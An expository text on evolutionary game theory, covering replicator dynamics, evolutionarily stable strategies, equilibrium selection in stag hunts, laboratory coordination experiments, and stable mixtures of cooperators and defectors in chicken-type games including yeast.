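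In the stag hunt, cooperation spreads only if more than two-thirds of the population cooperates at the start. With 70% cooperators, a cooperator earns 0.4 and a defector 0.35, so cooperation grows, and it grows faster as it becomes more common. With 60%, a cooperator earns 0.2 and a defector 0.3, so cooperation disappears. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) notes that the stag hunt is the only one of the four games in which the outcome depends on the starting share of cooperators.

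In chicken, the rarer strategy earns more. When 10% of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 0.46 and a defector 0.14, and when 90% cooperates, a cooperator earns 0.94 and a defector 1.26. The population therefore moves to 50% cooperators, provided that both strategies are present at the start. Leader and hero follow the same pattern but settle at 60% and 80% cooperators, respectively.

In the harmony game, cooperators get a higher payoff than defectors at every x. A population that starts with 1% cooperators reaches 99% after about 21 units of time, where one unit is the time in which a payoff advantage of 1 multiplies the ratio of cooperators to defectors by about 2.7. *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* (2015) lists this case by its name in biology, "by-product mutualism", since others benefit as a side effect of an act that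 already benefits the actor.

These directions of movement do not depend on the exact form of the equation. Cressman and Apaloo point out that, with two strategies, the same states are stable under any rule by which a strategy's share grows exactly when it earns more than the other. Sigmund compares the replicator equation with a rule under which a few individuals at a time switch to the best reply to the current population. With two strategies, the rules differ only in details. In chicken, for example, the population reaches the mixture in a finite time under the best-reply rule but only approaches it under the replicator equation.

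### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Biologists had a test for stability before they had the replicator equation. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) tried to explain why animals of the same species often fight with restraint. In many snake species, for instance, males wrestle without using their fangs. The accepted explanation was that restraint is good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price looked instead for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that would survive competition between individuals.

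The precise definition has two parts. Let E(I, J) be the payoff of strategy I against strategy J. Then I is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if every other strategy J satisfies one of these conditions:

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

The first condition covers meetings with residents, which are nearly all meetings when mutants are rare. A mutant that does worse than residents in these meetings dies out. If the two do equally well against residents, the mutant dies out only if residents do better in the rare meetings with mutants.

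Maynard Smith and Price's simulation shows why the second part matters. They set five fighting strategies against one another, with 2,000 simulated contests for each pairing. "Retaliator" fights by convention unless its opponent fights dangerously, while "Mouse" never fights dangerously. Each averaged 29.0 against both its own kind and the other. Maynard Smith and Price describe Retaliator as an ESS, but it does not quite meet their formal definition, because selection does not remove Mouse. The share of Mouse can drift upwards by chance, and if it passes 7%, a strategy that probes for weak opponents replaces Retaliator as the most common type.

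In a symmetric game with two pure strategies, cooperation is an ESS if R is above T, or if R equals T and S is above P. Defection is an ESS if P is above S, or if P equals S and T is above R. A strategy that forms a strict equilibrium with itself is always an ESS, because it meets the first condition against every mutant. Cooperation is therefore an ESS in the stag hunt and in harmony, and defection is an ESS in the stag hunt and in the prisoner's dilemma.

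A mixed equilibrium is never strict, so it has to pass on the second condition. Suppose that residents cooperate with probability q\* and a mutant with probability p. Both earn the same against residents. Against the mutant, the resident's lead over the mutant is (q\* - p) times the advantage of cooperating at p. In the two games with a mixed equilibrium this gives

- chicken: (1/2 - p)(0.4 - 0.8p) = 0.8(p - 1/2)²
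- stag hunt: (2/3 - p)(1.5p - 1) = -1.5(p - 2/3)².

The first is positive for every mutant, so cooperating half the time is an ESS in chicken. The second is negative for every mutant, so cooperating two-thirds of the time is not an ESS in the stag hunt. If individuals cannot randomise, perhaps because their genes fix a single action, the stable outcome in chicken is instead a population of half cooperators and half defectors. Szabó and Fáth call this an evolutionarily stable state.

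Taylor and Jonker proved that an ESS is an attractor of the replicator equation, apart from exceptional payoffs, and noted that the reverse also holds with two strategies. The games here have two strategies, so the payoff test for an ESS and the replicator equation always give the same answer. With three strategies the answers can differ, as in a game Taylor and Jonker constructed with an attractor that is not an ESS.

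They also remark that a population returns to an ESS even after a large disturbance, as long as none of the original strategies has died out. That cannot be true of the stag hunt, which has two ESSs. Hofbauer and Sigmund limit the claim to an ESS that uses every available strategy, like the mixture in chicken. Otherwise, an ESS resists invaders only up to a certain share of the population, which they call the invasion barrier. In the example stag hunt, the barrier is one-third for defectors invading cooperators and two-thirds for cooperators invading defectors.

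### Resisting invasion and being able to invade

A stable strategy persists once it is common, but it may be unable to spread when rare. Whether cooperation is stable depends on T and R, the payoffs to a rare defector and to the cooperators around it. Whether it can spread depends on S and P, the payoffs to a rare cooperator and to the defectors around it.

| | Rare defectors die out (T below R) | Rare defectors spread (T above R) |
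|---|---|---|
| **Rare cooperators spread (S above P)** | Harmony: everyone cooperates | Chicken, leader, hero: a lasting mixture |
| **Rare cooperators die out (S below P)** | Stag hunt: everyone cooperates or nobody does | Prisoner's dilemma: nobody cooperates |

Lowering T below R protects established cooperators, while raising S above P lets a few cooperators spread among defectors. A strict cooperative equilibrium requires only that T be below R, so cooperation in the stag hunt can be stable and still never arise in a population of defectors.

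This difference matters to anyone who can change the payoffs. Suppose only 1% of a population in the example prisoner's dilemma still cooperates. A fine of 0.9 for defecting on a cooperator lowers T from 1.4 to 0.5 and turns the game into a stag hunt, but the cooperators still die out because they lose 1 whenever they meet a defector. A payment of 1.4 for cooperating with a defector instead raises S from -1 to 0.4 and turns the game into chicken, and the share of cooperators rises to one-half.

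The fine and the payment together produce the harmony game, and cooperation spreads to everyone. The payment can stop once cooperators make up more than two-thirds of the population, which takes about 13 units of time from a start of 1%, because the fine alone is then enough for cooperation to keep spreading until everyone cooperates. The fine has to stay, because without it the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. With the payment alone, cooperation never rises above one-half, and it disappears when the payment ends.

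Some situations rule out one of the two properties. *Resonant Amplification of Demographic Noise in Stochastic Common-Pool Resource Dynamics* (2026) models the use of a shared resource and calls T - R and P - S "invasion quantities". In its model T - R is always positive, so established cooperators can never keep defectors out. The game is chicken if rare cooperators can spread and a prisoner's dilemma if they can't.

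*A very short intro to evolutionary game theory*, a teaching text, calls a strategy "unbeatable" if it earns more than any rival strategy would, whether the opponent plays the strategy itself or the rival. Cooperation is unbeatable when R is above T and S is above P, which is the definition of a harmony game. Hunting stag is evolutionarily stable but not unbeatable, because a lone stag hunter among hare hunters gets less than they do.

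### What the model leaves out

The replicator equation describes an infinite population, where chance has no effect. In a finite population, chance makes the shares fluctuate, and without mutation one of the two strategies eventually dies out, even in chicken. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* therefore studies the probability that cooperators take over, and shows that the replicator equation is a limiting case when payoffs only weakly influence who copies whom. A small population also changes the payoffs, because nobody plays against themselves. If one cooperator and three defectors all play chicken with one another, the cooperator earns 0.4 from each defector, or 1.2 in total. Each defector earns 1.4 from the cooperator and nothing from the other defectors, so the cooperator does worse even though S is above P. With four defectors, the cooperator earns 1.6, more than each defector's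 1.4.

The results also depend on the assumption that individuals play many times before anyone changes strategy. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, varied the number of meetings between changes. In their stag hunt, the population behaved as the replicator equation predicts only when that number reached about 100. With a single meeting between changes, one of the two stable states disappeared, because only the two partners had payoffs to compare. In a mixed pair, the cooperator earns S and the defector earns T, so defectors have the advantage whenever T is greater than S, as it is in the example harmony game.

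Violating other assumptions changes the results less. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025) assumes weak selection to derive a replicator equation for games in a fluctuating environment. When selection is stronger, the number of rest points stays the same and their positions hardly change.

The model assumes that players meet at random and have no memory, so cooperators cannot favour one another. If cooperators met each other more often than by chance, or could refuse to cooperate with a known defector, their average payoff would no longer be xR + (1 - x)S. The prediction that cooperation dies out in the prisoner's dilemma therefore applies to strangers who meet at random.

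The equation doesn't include mutation or experimentation, so a strategy that is absent stays absent. Even in a harmony game, a population of only defectors remains that way until someone tries cooperating. A little random switching is enough to start the spread of cooperation in harmony and chicken, but it does little in the stag hunt. If 1% of individuals switch at random in each unit of time, a stag hunt population that starts with only defectors will contain about 1% cooperators, far below the two-thirds that cooperation needs to grow.

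## When cooperation and defection are both stable, which one does a population settle on?

In a coordination game such as the stag hunt, cooperation spreads only if the share of cooperators starts above the threshold q\* = (P - S) / [(P - S) + (R - T)]. This leaves open why a population would start above or below the threshold, and whether chance could later move it across.

Changing a single payoff in a stag hunt can greatly change q\*, the share of cooperators above which cooperation spreads. In the example game at (-1, 0.5), someone who cooperates with a defector loses 1, and q\* is 0.67. In a game at (-0.2, 0.5), that person loses only 0.2, and q\* is 0.29. Both figures assume that partners meet at random. If cooperators met one another more often than that, cooperation could spread from a smaller share.

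### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two standards for choosing between equilibria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player a higher payoff. Mutual cooperation payoff-dominates mutual defection in every coordination game, because R is greater than P by convention.

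Risk dominance depends on how much a player would lose by leaving an equilibrium alone. This loss is R - T at mutual cooperation and P - S at mutual defection. Harsanyi and Selten multiply the two players' losses at each equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product risk dominates the other. In a symmetric game both players have the same loss, so cooperation is risk dominant if

R - T > P - S, or equivalently R + S > T + P.

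Against a partner who cooperates with probability 1/2, a cooperator earns (R + S)/2 on average and a defector earns (T + P)/2. Cooperation is therefore risk dominant if it earns more against such a partner. Cooperating is the better reply whenever the partner cooperates with a probability above q\*, so this condition holds exactly when q\* is below 1/2.

In the game at (-1, 0.5), cooperating against an opponent who chooses by coin toss earns 0 on average and defecting earns 0.25, so defection is risk dominant. In the milder game, cooperating earns 0.4 and defecting 0.25, so cooperation is risk dominant. With R = 1 and P = 0, the boundary between these two cases is the line T = 1 + S. Cooperation is always risk dominant in the payoff order R, P, S, T (the two friends choosing a café), because R exceeds P and S exceeds T. In the stag hunt and assurance orders, risk dominance depends on the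 sizes of the payoffs as well as their ranking.

Payoff dominance and risk dominance conflict when q\* is above 1/2. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance in such cases, but Harsanyi reversed this in 1995 and made risk dominance the criterion.

Talking beforehand may not help the players either. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise to cooperate in a stag hunt carries no information, because even a player who intends to defect wants the partner to cooperate. In both stag hunts here, a defector earns 0.5 from a partner who believes the promise and 0 from one who does not. In assurance games, by contrast, T is below P, so a player who intends to defect prefers a partner who defects too and has no reason to make a false promise.

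### Why rare errors can select an equilibrium

Neither standard explains how a population reaches the equilibrium it picks out. Two papers in the January 1993 issue of *Econometrica* offered a mechanism. Kandori, Mailath and Rob, in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which the more successful action tends to spread but individuals sometimes change their action at random. H. Peyton Young, in *The Evolution of Conventions*, let players respond to a sample of recent games and occasionally make mistakes. Because the errors never stop in either model, a large number of them will eventually coincide, whereas an evolutionarily stable strategy only has to survive a small invasion.

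Suppose 20 players all play one another in every round. Each player chooses the action that would have earned more against the others' choices in the previous round, but with a small probability ε takes the other action by mistake.

Without errors, a population in which everyone cooperates stays that way, and so does one in which everyone defects. Errors let the population move from any state to any other, so in the long run it spends a fixed share of rounds in each state, regardless of where it started.

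In the game at (-1, 0.5), cooperating is the better reply only if more than two-thirds of the others cooperate. It therefore takes 14 errors in the same round to move a population of 20 from defection to cooperation, but only seven to move it back, since seven errors leave 13 cooperators. The chance of 14 simultaneous errors is roughly proportional to ε^14, and the chance of seven to ε^7. As ε gets smaller, the first becomes negligible compared with the second, and the population spends almost all its time defecting.

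In the milder game the count goes the other way, and the population spends almost all its time cooperating. These are the average waits when each player errs 1% of the time:

| Game | q\* | Errors needed to leave defection | Average wait | Errors needed to leave cooperation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (-1, 0.5) | 0.67 | 14 | 3 × 10²³ rounds | 7 | 1.4 billion rounds |
| (-0.2, 0.5) | 0.29 | 6 | 29 million rounds | 15 | 7 × 10²⁵ rounds |

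A population of N players needs about q\*N errors to leave defection and about (1 - q\*)N to leave cooperation. Rare errors therefore favour cooperation if q\* is below 1/2, which is the condition for cooperation to be risk-dominant. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends in it does not shrink to zero as errors become rarer. In these models, only the risk-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable.

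### Objections to counting errors

Even where errors favour cooperation, the waits in the table are very long. A group of 20 players who start by defecting needs 29 million rounds on average to switch to cooperation. With 200 players, the switch takes 57 simultaneous errors, and the average wait exceeds 10⁶⁰ rounds. Over any period that matters in practice, such a population keeps defecting.

Glenn Ellison showed in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) that the wait can be short if people interact only with their neighbours. Suppose 200 players stand in a ring and each plays the milder game with both neighbours. A player with one cooperating and one defecting neighbour averages 0.4 by cooperating and 0.25 by defecting. If two adjacent players cooperate by mistake, they have a reason to continue and the players on either side have a reason to join them. The cluster grows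 by two players per round until it fills the ring. With errors at 1%, such a pair appears about once in 50 rounds, and the number of errors required does not rise with the size of the population.

This mechanism speeds up the spread of whichever action is risk dominant. In the game at (-1, 0.5), a player with one cooperating and one defecting neighbour averages 0 by cooperating and 0.25 by defecting, so defection spreads in the same way from two adjacent defectors through a ring of cooperators.

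James Bergin and Barton Lipman objected in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (1996) that counting errors shows which equilibrium lasts only if errors are about as likely in one state as in the other. Suppose that players in the game at (-1, 0.5) err with probability ε when everyone defects, but with probability ε³ when everyone cooperates. The chance of seven errors among cooperators is then proportional to ε²¹, which for small ε is much less than the chance of 14 errors among defectors, proportional to ε¹⁴. The population therefore spends almost all its time cooperating. Bergin and Lipman proved that, with suitably chosen error rates, either equilibrium can be the one that survives in the long run.

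A fixed ratio between the two error rates doesn't change the result. Even if cooperators make errors a tenth as often as defectors, for example, seven errors among cooperators are still more likely than 14 among defectors once ε is small enough. Unequal error rates could also favour defection. People may be more careful when they lose more by a mistake, and in this game the first person to defect among cooperators loses 0.5, while the first to cooperate among defectors loses 1. Errors would then be rarer among defectors, which makes defection even harder to leave.

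In *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (1996), Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo kept the errors but changed how players learn. Their players meet in random pairs and copy whichever action earned more on average, and the population settles on the efficient equilibrium.

In the same game at (-1, 0.5), with 20 players who each meet one other player per round, a population of defectors can switch to cooperation after two errors. Two players who cooperate by mistake usually meet defectors and lose 1 each, but they have a 1 in 19 chance of meeting each other. If they do, they earn 1 each while every defector earns 0, and everyone copies them. With a 1% error rate, this switch takes about a thousand rounds on average. Switching from cooperation to defection takes at least five errors. If five defectors each meet a cooperator, they earn 0.5 each, while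 the 15 cooperators average only 0.33. If only four defectors each meet a cooperator, both groups average 0.5.

Risk dominance thus depends on players responding to what an action would earn against the whole population. Players who copy observed success also respond to luck, which can favor cooperation in a stag hunt because mutual cooperation has the largest payoff. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) similarly finds that two individuals who learn from experience without knowing the payoffs reach mutual cooperation if they learn slowly and are prone to mistakes.

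### The one-third rule

Population geneticists usually study one mutant at a time, and Martin Nowak, Akira Sasaki, Christine Taylor and Drew Fudenberg applied this approach to cooperation in *Emergence of Cooperation and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations* (2004). In their model, a single cooperator appears among N - 1 defectors. At each step one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. Fitness is 1 - w plus w times the average payoff, so w measures the strength of selection. Eventually the cooperator's descendants either take over the population or die out.

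If w is zero, payoffs don't matter, and the cooperator's descendants take over with probability 1/N. Selection helps the cooperator if it raises this probability above 1/N. Nowak and colleagues found that, in a large population under weak selection, it does so if q\* is below 1/3.

The fraction comes from where an invasion spends its time. Every invasion starts with very few cooperators, and most end there, so their payoffs at low shares matter most. Under weak selection, the advantage of cooperating at share x counts with weight 1 - x. Adding up over all shares gives

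∫ (1 - x)[x(R - T) + (1 - x)(S - P)] dx = (R - T)/6 - (P - S)/3,

where x runs from 0 to 1. The result is positive if R - T is more than twice P - S, which is the same as q\* < 1/3. With these weights the average share of cooperators is one-third, so the rule amounts to asking whether cooperating would earn more than defecting in a population with one-third cooperators.

In such a population, cooperators earn 0.5 less than defectors in the game at (-1, 0.5) and 0.03 more in the milder game. With N = 100 and w = 0.01, a single cooperator takes over with a probability of about 0.8% in the first game and 1.01% in the second, compared with 1% by chance. The benefit in the milder game is tiny because 0.29 is just below 1/3. It disappears in populations of 23 or fewer, where it matters more that individuals do not play against themselves.

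By the same reasoning, selection helps a single defector take over a population of cooperators if q\* is above 2/3. If q\* is between 1/3 and 2/3, selection works against a single newcomer of either type. In the game at (-1, 0.5), q\* is exactly 2/3.

If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, a population switches between full cooperation and full defection, and spends more time in whichever state is easier to enter than to leave. In a large population, that state is cooperation if q\* is below 1/2, so the risk-dominant state is again favored, but much less strongly. With N = 100 and w = 0.01, the population in the game at (-1, 0.5) spends only about 56% of its time in full defection.

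The one-third rule holds only if selection is weak relative to population size. If selection is strong and the population is large, cooperation that starts with a single cooperator almost never spreads far enough for cooperators to earn more than defectors, even if q\* is well below 1/3.

### Stag hunts in the laboratory

Experiments with people run for 8 to 100 rounds, which is far too short to test what rare errors do in the long run. They can show how people play at first and whether cooperation grows or shrinks after that.

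Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled data from eight earlier experiments. The 970 subjects changed partners during the session and could not talk before choosing. Cooperation is payoff dominant in every stag hunt, so if payoff dominance guides people's choices, everyone should cooperate. But by the eighth round, cooperation ranged from 0% to 90% across the treatments with q\* of 1/2 or more. In the two treatments where cooperation was risk dominant, nearly everyone cooperated.

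Some of the pooled treatments had a q\* of exactly 1/2, so neither action was risk dominant. In those treatments, 69% of subjects cooperated in the first round and 90% in the eighth. The replicator equation predicts this increase because cooperation started above the threshold, while risk dominance makes no prediction when q\* is 1/2.

One of the eight experiments tested whether anything besides q\* matters. Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, gave 192 subjects one of three games, which they played for 75 rounds in groups of eight. In all three, q\* is 0.8. The games differ in how much a player gains by choosing the better reply, which Battalio and colleagues call the optimization premium. Below are the original payoffs, with the rates of cooperation in the pooled data:

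| R, S, T, P | Advantage of cooperating at share x | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 0, 35, 40 | 50x - 40 | 53% | 31% |
| 45, 0, 40, 20 | 25x - 20 | 70% | 55% |
| 45, 0, 42, 12 | 15x - 12 | 75% | 71% |

(The last row includes sessions from a later experiment whose payoffs are the same after rescaling.) All three groups started below the threshold and cooperation fell in each, fastest where the wrong choice lowered payoffs the most. In the replicator equation, too, a larger difference in payoffs makes a population move faster without changing its direction.

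Another explanation is that the games also differ in how safe it is to defect. The partner's choice changes a defector's payoff by only 5 points in the first game, 20 in the second and 30 in the third, while it changes a cooperator's payoff by 45 in all three. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* varied the safety of defecting and the optimization premium separately in three further stag hunts. Raising the premium alone had no effect on how often people chose each action. Making defection relatively safer while holding the premium constant led many more people to defect. The speed of the decline in the first game may therefore be due more to the safety of defecting than to how much a player loses by choosing wrongly.

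Most of the earlier experiments used games with a q\* between 0.67 and 0.8, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran one with a wider range. Seventy students played 16 stag hunts side by side on one screen for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. The table shows the percentage who cooperated in the first and last rounds, with q\* in brackets. The payoffs are rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0.

| | S = -0.67 | S = -1 | S = -1.33 | S = -1.67 |
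|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.83 | 60 to 50 (0.80) | 51 to 21 (0.86) | 39 to 11 (0.89) | 40 to 9 (0.91) |
| T = 0.17 | 73 to 84 (0.44) | 56 to 36 (0.55) | 47 to 20 (0.62) | 44 to 10 (0.67) |
| T = -0.5 | 84 to 96 (0.31) | 74 to 80 (0.40) | 59 to 40 (0.47) | 43 to 19 (0.53) |
| T = -1.17 | 84 to 97 (0.24) | 81 to 96 (0.32) | 73 to 91 (0.38) | 63 to 57 (0.43) |

Risk dominance predicts the direction of change in 14 of the 16 games. Cooperation fell in all eight games where q\* is above 1/2 and rose in six of the eight where it is below. Comparing q\* with the share who cooperated in the first round does about as well, with 13 correct. The two rules differ only in the game with q\* = 0.55, where 56% cooperated at first and cooperation then fell. Because so many groups started with cooperation near one-half, this experiment cannot distinguish between the two rules.

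Risk dominance does less well at predicting how many people cooperate. In the game with q\* = 0.47, cooperation is risk dominant, yet only 40% cooperated in the last round, compared with 50% in a game with q\* = 0.80. With q\* = 0.43, cooperation rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another, although both groups played the same game. A theory that selects one equilibrium from the payoffs alone cannot explain this difference, but a threshold can if the groups start on different sides of it or chance pushes one of them across early on.

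Dal Bó and colleagues tested several explanations for the remaining variation. Risk aversion did not explain it. Another 70 students behaved almost identically when their points counted as chances of winning a fixed prize, a method meant to make them neutral towards risk. Playing one game at a time made a large difference. Groups that played only the game with q\* = 0.62 reached high rates of cooperation, although defection is risk dominant in it. Cooperation in the same game had ended at 20% when it was one of 16.

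The number of available actions did not explain this difference, since groups with five actions instead of two behaved much like the other groups that played a single game. But when students had 16 games on the screen, they cooperated more in the first round of a game if the games next to it favoured cooperation. Some of the variation may also come from who is in the group. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025), in *Coordination and Cooperation*, found that people who cooperate in a stag hunt are more likely to cooperate in indefinitely repeated games.

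The best evidence for payoff dominance comes from an experiment in which the game changed each round. Frederick Rankin, John Van Huyck and Raymond Battalio (2000), in *Strategic Similarity and Emergent Conventions*, had groups of eight play 75 similar stag hunts. Cooperating paid 370 if the partner also cooperated and nothing otherwise. Defecting paid a sure amount y, drawn anew each round from 1 to 369. In this game q\* is y/370, so cooperation is risk dominant if y is below 185. The experimenters also switched the labels and added a small random amount to all the payoffs to keep subjects from just repeating an action. The groups most often settled on payoff dominance as their rule.

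In *Coordination and Transfer*, Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) repeated this experiment with 12 groups. They counted a group as having settled on a rule if at least 80% of its choices in the last 15 rounds followed it. Eight groups settled on the payoff-dominant action, and four of these cooperated every time. No group settled on the risk-dominant action or on always taking the sure amount.

One possible reason is that the groups began with so much cooperation. On average, 85% of choices in the first 15 rounds were cooperative, which is above the threshold for any y up to 314, though the share was probably lower in the rounds with the highest y. Games with a low y, in which cooperating is an easy choice, may also have taught people to expect cooperation in the harder ones. Cooper and Van Huyck found that such expectations can carry over even to an unfamiliar game. After the stag hunts, their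 subjects played a coordination game in which eight people each chose a number from 1 to 7 and did best together if everyone chose 7. They chose higher numbers than people who had not played the stag hunts.

Van Huyck, Viriyavipart and Brown (2018), in *When less information is good enough*, used a similar design to test the theory of global games, which also predicts risk dominance. Cooperating paid 500 if the partner cooperated and 100 if not. Defecting paid a sure amount Q, which changed each round and was sometimes above 500 or below 100. The theory applies when each player sees only a slightly inaccurate private estimate of Q. If a player's estimate is just under 500, the partner's may be over 500, in which case the partner will certainly defect, so defecting is safer. This makes defecting safer at slightly lower estimates too, and the same reasoning then applies to estimates lower still.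 A matching argument runs upwards from below 100, where cooperating is certainly better. The two arguments meet at 300, where both actions pay the same on average against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

Subjects still cooperated at values of Q well above 300, whether they saw Q exactly or only an estimate. Among those who saw it exactly, estimated cut-offs ranged from 344 to 504, excluding two subjects who chose almost at random. The most common exact rule subjects reported was to cooperate whenever Q was below 500, as payoff dominance recommends. Van Huyck and colleagues caution that this may reflect peculiarities of the design rather than a general superiority of payoff dominance.

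The experiments thus support using the threshold q\* rather than either of Harsanyi and Selten's standards. Cooperation becomes more common as q\* falls, with no sharp change at 1/2. When q\* is in the middle range, the result also depends on how many people cooperate at the start, which experience with other games can change.

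## When it pays to do the opposite of one's partner, do cooperators survive?

In anti-coordination games such as chicken, each action earns more than the other when it is rare. Neither cooperators nor defectors can drive the other type out, so a large population of strangers that starts with both types always settles at the same mixture. Depending on the game, the population may be better or worse off than if everyone cooperated.

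### The stable share and its payoff

The population settles at the share of cooperators at which both types earn the same. This share depends on the gain from cooperating with a defector, S - P, and the gain from defecting on a cooperator, T - R:

q\* = (S - P) / [(S - P) + (T - R)].

At this point the population's average payoff equals a defector's. With R = 1 and P = 0, a defector earns T from each cooperator and nothing from other defectors, and the average is

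q\*T = ST / (S + T - 1).

| Game | (S, T) | Stable share of cooperators | Average payoff in the mixture | Average if everyone cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | (0.4, 1.4) | 50% | 0.7 | 1 |
| Leader | (1.5, 2) | 60% | 1.2 | 1 |
| Hero | (2, 1.5) | 80% | 1.2 | 1 |

Subtracting 1 from the average shows when the mixture pays more than universal cooperation:

ST / (S + T - 1) - 1 = (S - 1)(T - 1) / (S + T - 1).

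T is above 1 in every anti-coordination game, so whether the mixture has a higher payoff than universal cooperation depends only on S. Its payoff is lower in chicken games, where S is below 1, and higher in leader and hero games, where S is above 1.

A larger temptation to defect also has opposite effects on the average payoff in the two cases. If T rises from 1.4 to 1.8 in the chicken game, the share of cooperators falls to one-third and the average payoff falls from 0.7 to 0.6. Even defectors earn less, because they meet fewer cooperators. In the leader game, raising T from 2 to 3 also reduces the share of cooperators, to 43%, but the average payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.29.

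### Is the mixture a failure of cooperation?

Cooperation partly fails in chicken. A quarter of meetings are between two defectors, who earn nothing, like two drivers who both stay in their cars behind a snowdrift. Half are between a cooperator and a defector, who earn 0.9 each on average, and only the remaining quarter are between two cooperators, who earn the full 1 each. The population still does much better than in the prisoner's dilemma, where the average payoff falls to 0.

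If everyone cooperated in leader, every driver would wait at every junction. The 40% who defect make the average payoff higher than it would be under universal cooperation. The average would be higher still if strangers chose the same action less often. Both drivers wait in 36% of meetings and collide in 16%, so one goes while the other waits in only 48%. In hero, both players cooperate in 64% of meetings and both defect in 4%.

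Changing the share of cooperators would hardly help, since even the best share for strangers, 70% in both games, gives an average payoff of only 1.225. Partners who meet repeatedly can average 1.75 by taking turns cooperating, but strangers need some other way to decide who cooperates.

### Cooperating and cheating yeast

In 2009 Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden tested whether such a mixture forms among living cells. Baker's yeast prefers the simple sugars glucose and fructose. When it has only sucrose, it can make the enzyme invertase, which splits sucrose into those two sugars. This happens near the cell wall, and most of the sugar drifts away to other cells. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a commentary on later work, a cell captures only about 1% of the sugar it releases but bears the whole burden of making the enzyme.

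Gore and his colleagues created a strain of cheats that did not make invertase and let it compete with cooperators. In most cases, the two strains reached an equilibrium in which both survived. MIT News' *The games microbes play* (2009) reports that this happened regardless of the starting numbers. The replicator equation predicts this result for chicken, but not for a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

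This result depends on the captured 1%, because cheaters would always grow faster if all the sugar drifted away. But the private share alone cannot explain why both strains survive. If each unit of sugar added the same amount to growth, the captured sugar would either always make up for the growth lost to producing the enzyme or never do so, and one strain would displace the other. Both strains can survive only if the private share adds more to growth when sugar is scarce.

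Suppose that growth equals the square root of the sugar available to a cell, and that making the enzyme reduces growth by 0.02. When cooperators are very rare, a cooperator has only its own 0.01 units of sugar and grows by 0.1 before the cost, while cheats barely grow. When nearly everyone cooperates, a cooperator has 1 unit and a cheat has 0.99, so the private share adds only 0.005 to growth, which is less than the cost. Cooperators therefore outgrow cheats only when they are rare. They settle at about 6% of the population, where growth is about 0.24, compared with 0.98 if all cells cooperated.

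This illustration resembles chicken, in which cheats lower the population's payoff. But in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) used experiments and a mathematical model to show that a mixture of cheating and cooperating yeast strains could do better than cooperators alone. Meadows (2010) notes in *The Upside of Slackers*, a summary of that work, that about a tenth of yeast strains are cheats.

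For pairs of strangers, a mixture can be the best composition only if S + T is above 2R. The best share of cooperators is then

(S + T) / [2(S + T - 1)],

again with R = 1 and P = 0. In the chicken game at (0.4, 1.8), which meets this condition, the best share is 92%, with an average of 1.008, but selection leads to 33% and an average of 0.6. A finding that some cheats are good for the group therefore does not show that natural selection produces the right number of them.

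The two-player table only approximates yeast, because each cell shares sugar with many others at once. The model also holds population size constant, although the amount of sugar produced may change the number of cells.

### Fixed types and individuals who randomise

The yeast mixture consists of two fixed types, but individuals that vary their behaviour can produce the same overall share of each behaviour. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, drew this distinction for the hawk-dove game, the biologists' version of chicken. Two animals compete for a resource worth V. A "hawk" escalates until it wins or is injured, and a "dove" displays but retreats if the other escalates. Injury reduces a hawk's payoff by D. Two hawks are equally likely to win, and so are two doves. If D is greater than V, the only ESS is to escalate with probability V/D.

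Displaying is the cooperative action here. If payoffs are rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, then S = 1 - V/D, T = 1 + V/D, and the average payoff in the mixture is 1 - (V/D)². When the harm from an injury is twice the value of the resource, half the animals escalate and the average payoff is 0.75.

Maynard Smith and Parker point out that evolution could produce either individuals that always behave the same way or individuals that randomise. In a very large population, selection does not favour either arrangement, or any mix of the two, over another with the same overall rate of escalation, because a random opponent is equally likely to escalate in each.

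The difference matters after a disturbance. If a disease kills most of the doves in a population of fixed types, nearly all contests are between hawks until selection restores the balance. If every animal randomises, the survivors still escalate half the time. Maynard Smith and Parker caution that the two arrangements can also differ in stability when there are more than two pure strategies. Sexual reproduction may also keep a population from reaching the exact proportions that the ESS requires.

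### How long a mixture lasts

Fixed types have another weakness: in a finite population without mutation, chance eventually removes one of them.

Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* (2006), calculated how long this takes. They used the same model as the one-third rule, but set fitness equal to payoff. They found the average number of steps for a single newcomer's descendants to take over, counting only the cases in which they do. This average is the same for a cooperator among defectors as for a defector among cooperators, although their chances of success usually differ.

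If payoffs make no difference, a takeover in a population of N individuals needs N(N - 1) steps on average, or 9,900 for N = 100. If at least one pure strategy is an ESS, as in harmony, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, the time grows only in proportion to N ln N in large populations. In anti-coordination games it grows exponentially, roughly in proportion to

√N × e^(kN),

where k depends on the payoffs. Selection pushes the population back towards the mixture after every small departure. Chance must outweigh selection over a number of steps that rises with N, and the probabilities of these steps multiply.

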